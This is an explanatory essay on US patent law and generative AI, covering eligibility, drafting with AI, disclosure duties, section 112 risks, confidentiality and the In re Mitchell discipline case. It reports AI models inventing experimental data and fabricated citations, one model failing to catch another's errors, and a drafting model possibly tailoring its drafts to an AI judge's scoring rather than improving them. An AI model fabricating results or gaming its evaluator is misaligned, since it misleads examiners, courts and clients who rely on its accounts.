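AI.Law also alleges that Eve Legal is liable for infringement by its customers. A company that drafts a patent application with someone else's patented method might therefore have to pay damages, but this would not make its own invention ineligible.

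### "Inventive concept" and the flash of genius

The phrase "inventive concept" resembles the test that Congress abolished in 1952, which supports a serious argument that the manner-of-invention clause should apply to it. Congress had replaced the requirement of "invention" with nonobviousness, but in *Alice* the Supreme Court told judges to look for something "inventive" again, this time under section 101. The second step of the *Alice* test also discounts anything "well-understood, routine, conventional", which sounds like the ordinary mechanic's work in the door-knob case. If the clause covers every requirement of patentability, as Abbott argues, it should also cover the requirement of an inventive concept.

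The inventive concept has to be in the claim. Suppose one banker thought of the settlement method in *Alice* in a second, another worked on it for ten years, and a third got it from a model. If all three wrote the same claim, it would fail for the same reason. Justice Thomas did not discuss how anyone came up with the method, while Justice Douglas had remarked on Mead's skill in *Cuno*. The Court in *Alice* looked at what a claim added to an idea to decide whether it was only a "drafting effort designed to monopolize" the idea, though that phrase sounds like a comment on the applicant's motives.

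*Myriad* is further evidence against comparing the eligibility test to the flash-of-genius test. The Court wrote that even a "brilliant" discovery does not by itself satisfy section 101. The flash-of-genius test required brilliance, but a brilliant inventor can still fail the eligibility test if she claims little more than a law of nature she discovered.

A court applying *Alice* refuses a patent because of what the claim contains, not how someone arrived at it, so the manner-of-invention clause does not conflict with *Alice*, even on Abbott's broad reading. The criticism is stronger as a complaint about vagueness. The Court declined in *Alice* to define an abstract idea, much as the justices had admitted by 1891 that they could not usefully define "invention". Applicants have good reason to want a clearer rule, but the clause does not provide one.

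## Writing the application with generative AI

A patent also needs an adequate written application, and the manner-of-invention clause has little to do with that requirement. The clause concerns how someone made the invention, while the application describes it, usually afterwards. If the description has too little detail for anyone to learn how to mix the chemist's paint additive, her patent fails whether she wrote the description herself or used AI.

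The manner-of-invention clause does not let an inventor avoid section 112 by arguing that writing the application was part of making the invention. An inventor who has built nothing could make that argument because, under patent law, a sufficiently complete application can substitute for building the invention. But an application can do so only if it satisfies section 112.

Applicants hardly need the manner-of-invention clause to justify drafting with AI, because no rule forbids it. The USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools* (April 2024) confirms that people may use such tools to write descriptions, claims and replies to examiners. The guidance applies existing regulations, which have the force of law, but does not have that force itself. The agency later withdrew its 2024 guidance on inventorship but kept this document, which the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence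 resources* page still listed as current in April 2026. Its passages on inventorship rely on the withdrawn test and are out of date to that extent.

### The person who signs

People who file papers with the USPTO have no general duty to mention that AI wrote them, unless the agency asks. The agency holds a person responsible for each paper. Nearly every paper needs a human signature, which the signer must enter personally. An AI tool can't sign a paper, enter someone else's signature, or have an account on the filing system, even as a member of a lawyer's support staff.

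Under 37 CFR 11.18, a USPTO regulation, anyone who signs or files a paper certifies that statements made from their own knowledge are true, that they believe their other statements to be true, and that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The rule applies to patent attorneys and to inventors who file without a lawyer. In its guidance, the USPTO warns that simply relying on an AI tool's accuracy "is not a reasonable inquiry", so the signer has to read the paper and check its facts and citations.

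If she doesn't, the USPTO can strike the paper, refer a lawyer for discipline or terminate the proceedings. It has terminated more than 3,800 applications for rule violations since the start of fiscal year 2025, though as part of a campaign against unauthorized representatives, not against AI.

### What an applicant must disclose

Another regulation, 37 CFR 1.56 or "Rule 56", covers inventors, their attorneys and others closely involved in an application. They must tell the USPTO everything they know that is material to patentability, and they can't hand this duty to a machine. Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, explains that using AI does not trigger the duty, but information that someone learns from it can. (An IDS, or information disclosure statement, is the form on which applicants list prior art.)

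Suppose the chemist asks a model whether anyone has used her mixture before, and it cites a 1994 German patent on the same ingredients. Once she has read the patent, she must disclose it if it is material, just as she would if a librarian had found it. If the model made the patent up, she has nothing to disclose.

A tool can also find too many documents. Some products fill in the disclosure form automatically, and the USPTO worries about long lists of irrelevant documents. The person who signs the form certifies that she has reviewed every item on it. Submitting many marginal references could itself violate the certification rule, because it causes needless delay and expense.

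Breaches of Rule 56 usually come to light in lawsuits, where a deliberate breach can make the patent unenforceable. In *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance*, the law firm Manatt advises litigators to prepare for accusations that an inventor withheld prior art or analyses that came from an AI tool.

The manner-of-invention clause does help applicants by narrowing what they must disclose. In *Life Technologies*, the inventors' silence about following a published paper was harmless because how they reached the enzyme did not affect whether it was obvious. By the same reasoning, the chemist need not disclose that a model searched for her mixture if the only issue is obviousness. But if she knows that the model supplied the complete idea, as in version 3 of the paint example, that fact bears on inventorship, and so on whether she can get a patent at all.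 The USPTO's guidance treats prompts and outputs as potentially material when there is a real question about who invented something.

### How fluent text can fail section 112

Section 112 includes two requirements that are easy to confuse. Written description requires the application to show that the inventor possessed the claimed invention on the filing date. Enablement requires it to teach a skilled person to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. The Federal Circuit confirmed in *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010) that an application must meet both, and held that the application itself must show possession. The chemist therefore can't make up for an inadequate description by producing her notebook later.

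Some errors in a generated draft are hard to spot because the draft reads like a competent patent. The most serious is invented data. Patents contain examples, so a model trained on thousands of them may make one up, such as "We stored the treated paint at minus 10 degrees for 48 hours, and it remained liquid." If nobody ran that test, the sentence is false, even if the paint would probably have stayed liquid.

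Patent law allows examples of experiments that nobody has run, which lawyers call prophetic examples. Under the USPTO's examination manual, applicants should write them in the present or future tense and save the past tense for work someone has done. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Promega* (2003), a case about an enzyme for copying DNA, the Federal Circuit upheld a finding that the inventors had misled the agency by describing in the past tense an experiment they had not run as described. Courts have since required stronger proof of intent to deceive. A chemist who overlooked one false AI-generated sentence would therefore have a better defense than one who knew it was false, but her patent would still contain a false experiment.

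A draft can also omit something that only the inventor knows. Suppose the mixture works only if the chemist warms one ingredient before adding the other, and her notes don't mention this because she does it by habit. If a model writes the instructions from those notes, they will read smoothly but won't work.

Another risk is that a drafting tool can easily turn one mixture into a claim to every mixture of a certain type that keeps paint from freezing, and list 10,000 variants in support. Such a claim may be invalid under the Supreme Court's decision in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen had claimed a class of antibodies, defined by what they did, but had identified only 26 by their structure. The Court held the claims invalid because scientists would have had to find the rest by trial and error. A generated list of 10,000 mixtures doesn't help if chemists must test each one to learn which work.

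Better AI could make broad claims easier to enable. If ordinary paint chemists have a model that reliably picks the working mixtures out of the list, they need less experimentation. But this argument is risky for the applicant, because a rival can use the same model as evidence that her mixture was obvious. She would then have to argue that chemists' tools could fill the gaps in her description but could not have found her invention.

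All these mistakes are best caught before filing. An applicant can delete a false example later but generally can't add technical information that the original application lacked, which patent law calls new matter. A US application may also rely on the filing date of an earlier foreign one. If a tool introduced an error into the foreign application, the applicant may lose the earlier date by correcting the error in the US version.

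Stanford's *Patent disclosures in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes stricter rules, such as requiring inventors to carry out some version of the invention before filing, or to meet a higher standard of disclosure if the technology is unproven. It also proposes bringing in outside experts, using AI to flag suspicious disclosures for examiners, and allowing more than the present nine months to challenge a disclosure.

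A requirement to try the invention before applying would stop many generated applications for things that don't work. It would not burden the paint chemist, who has already made her mixture, but it could exclude an inventor who needs a patent to raise money for a prototype. The higher disclosure standard seems better because it gives that inventor another way to qualify.

### A claim the chemist never thought of

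Suppose that in version 1 of the paint example, the model writes claims 1 to 6 from the chemist's notes and then adds claim 7. This claim covers the additive of claim 1 with a cellulose thickener that stops the ingredients from separating in storage. The chemist's notes don't mention separation or thickeners.

Claim 7 raises an inventorship question, although claim 1 does not. The USPTO's 2025 guidance requires a person to have formed the complete idea, as Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* confirms. The chemist had only part of the idea behind claim 7 before the model wrote the claim. She would probably have fared better under the withdrawn 2024 test, because the mixture was a significant contribution to claim 7 as well.

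She has some good arguments. She had the complete idea once she read the claim, and unlike in version 3, the main part of it was already hers. In *Solomon v. Kimberly-Clark* (2000), the Federal Circuit refused to treat a patent attorney as an inventor merely for helping a client define the client's invention, and a drafting tool does much the same job. But a thickener that solves a second problem adds to her invention instead of defining it. Claim 7 is therefore at real risk, though claims 1 to 6 should survive even if claim 7 is invalid.

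The application must also support claim 7. Courts look for possession in the document, so a detailed paragraph about the thickener could satisfy the written description requirement even though the chemist never thought of one, but a vague reference to "a suitable thickener" might not be enough. Enablement is uncertain because nobody has checked the chemistry. The thickener might react with one of the ingredients or make the paint too stiff to brush on.

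The chemist's oath covers only *a* claimed invention, so claim 1 is enough to make it true. But the USPTO's regulations forbid her to sign unless she has reviewed and understood the whole application, including the claims. She breaks that rule if she signs without reading claim 7, and if she reads it and realizes that the thickener came from the model, she knows something that may be material under Rule 56.

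The simplest fix is to delete claim 7 before filing. This usually gives up little protection, because a claim in the normal open-ended form covers products that contain extra ingredients. A rival who sold her mixture with a thickener would still infringe claim 1. She would lose only a fallback in case claim 1 turned out to be invalid.

She might want to keep the paragraph about the thickener in the description, but she should do so only if it is accurate. Once the application is published, the paragraph would count as prior art against other people. It could also count against her own company if the company tried to patent the thickener more than a year later.

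If the thickener is commercially valuable, she can go back to the laboratory. Merely confirming that the model's suggestion works would not make her its inventor. But if she finds that most cellulose thickeners fail and works out why one grade succeeds in a narrow range of amounts, she can replace claim 7 with a claim to what she worked out, and keep dated notes that show how she did it.

Attorneys added variants to their clients' applications long before AI. When a person contributes a real invention this way, the applicant can name that person as a joint inventor. The chemist can't name a model as an inventor, so she has to delete the claim or conceive something of her own.

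### Typing an invention into a chatbot

No US court appears to have decided whether typing an invention into a chatbot makes it public. Under the ordinary rules, a private conversation should not, because others in the field can't find it. Akopyan (2026), in *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights*, thinks some warnings about lost rights are justified but most misidentify what went wrong.

The danger is that the text later becomes public. If the chemist posts a link to the conversation where anyone can read it, she has probably disclosed her mixture, as she would by posting any other description of it. The case is harder if the provider trains a later model on her conversation and that model reproduces her formula in an answer to a competitor. The USPTO's guidance mentions the risk that confidential information will "filter into outputs", but one answer to one user is weak evidence that the formula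 was available to the public. The argument would be much stronger if the model produced the formula for any paint chemist who asked about freezing.

In the US, an inventor who discloses her own invention normally has a one-year grace period in which to file for a patent. Many other countries offer nothing comparable, and in Europe telling even one person who has no duty of confidence can count as making an invention public. A company that wants foreign patents therefore has good reason to use an AI service whose contract forbids the provider from training on the company's data or sharing it.

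Patent lawyers have a stricter duty, because they must make reasonable efforts to protect clients' information whether or not a leak would create prior art. In the guidance, the USPTO tells them to understand a tool's terms of use, privacy policy and security before using it.

Export law can also apply to a conversation with an AI tool, even one that stays secret. The tool's servers may be abroad, and giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A USPTO license to file patents abroad does not cover sending technical data overseas to prepare a *US* application. The chemist's additive is unlikely to be controlled, but a coating that hides aircraft from radar might well be.

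### *In re Mitchell*

The USPTO has already disciplined a patent attorney over AI-generated errors, though the errors were in court papers rather than a patent application. Brian Mitchell represented Magpul, a maker of firearms accessories, in a federal suit in Pennsylvania over ammunition magazines. He submitted a chart proposing meanings for ten terms in two patents. Such charts rely on a patent's "intrinsic record", which is its text and the history of its examination.

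According to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*, the chart cited the patents' written descriptions 22 times and their examination history 26 times, but only two of the 48 citations were real. Mitchell told the judge that he had uploaded the record and asked the AI to confirm that its quotations were verbatim and to check its work. He then gave the results to a second AI, which missed the errors and, in his words, "compounded the problem".

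IP Update's *Hallucinated help* reports that Mitchell corrected the chart within a day of the errors' discovery and that the court declined to impose sanctions. In a settlement that the USPTO approved on July 27, 2026, he accepted a public reprimand and agreed that he had violated rules on competence, diligence, misrepresentation and the administration of justice. He had never appeared before the agency, but it could discipline him because he was a registered patent attorney. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) points out that the false citations were to the patent's own record, not to case law.

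An approved settlement is weaker authority than a contested ruling, and this one does not affect the validity of Magpul's patents. But the same mistake could easily happen in a patent application. When an examiner rejects a claim over an earlier patent, the applicant often quotes that patent in reply to show how the invention differs. A fabricated quotation would mislead the examiner about the point in dispute.

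Mitchell's checks also show why the USPTO wants a person to read the document. Mitchell used one tool to draft and another to review, and the errors still reached the court (Kline, 2026, *In re Mitchell*). A second model is a useful check only if it compares each quotation with the source and doesn't make the same kinds of mistakes as the first. An ordinary text search for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotations in minutes.

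### How good the drafts are

Opinion about AI drafting has changed quickly. *AI Not Yet Ready To Take Patent Drafting Jobs, Attys Say* (Davis, 2023) reported that attorneys at a September 2023 event thought the technology was far from able to handle many drafting tasks. By October 2026, current and former Google and Meta lawyers at the conference Law360 covered said that AI drafts often won blind comparisons. Their present or former employers develop such technology, so their account is more useful as a sign of where practice is heading than as a measurement of the drafts' quality.

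An experiment from the same month offers firmer evidence. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Independent attorneys scored the lawyers' drafts without knowing who had used AI. Access to AI raised the quality of the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90.

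If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a gain of 0.38 standard deviations means that the average draft written with AI scores higher than about 65% of those written without it. If one draft were picked at random from each group, the AI-assisted draft would score higher about 61% of the time. That is a real improvement, but many unassisted drafts would still be better. Google paid for the study, and the firms in it already drafted patents for Google. The lawyers used a custom tool, and only 91 of them completed the full protocol.

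The study also measured lawyers working *with* AI, whereas the conference speakers compared AI drafts with human ones. The AEA RCT Registry entry *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which appears to be the registered plan for the same research, also includes a comparison of real patent drafts at firms that work with Google.

*Vibe Patenting* (Vinokur 2026) used one model to draft patents and another to judge them and suggest revisions. The judge's scores kept rising when the drafter followed its feedback, and a cheap drafter did nearly as well as a much more expensive one. But a patent attorney who graded the work independently agreed with the judge much more on some measures of quality than on others. Some of the improvement in scores may therefore come from tailoring the drafts to the judge rather than making them better.

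A high score is some evidence that a patent will hold up. An experienced reader can see whether the claims are clear, whether the description mentions every claimed feature, and whether an attorney has left the client without fallback positions. But she can't tell from the text whether anyone ran the experiment in example 3, whether the chemist thought of the thickener, or whether an old Japanese patent discloses the mixture. A convincing fabricated example might raise the score. To learn more about validity, researchers could give the graders the inventor's laboratory notes and count the statements that the notes don't support.

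Another result from Autor's study may be the most relevant to validity. The lawyers later reviewed an application without AI. Nordqvist reports that those with at least seven years' experience accounted for most of the gains from having used the tool, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. Three months is too short to learn much about careers. But a firm that has junior lawyers check its AI drafts is relying on the group whose reviewing, on this evidence, did not improve from using the tool.
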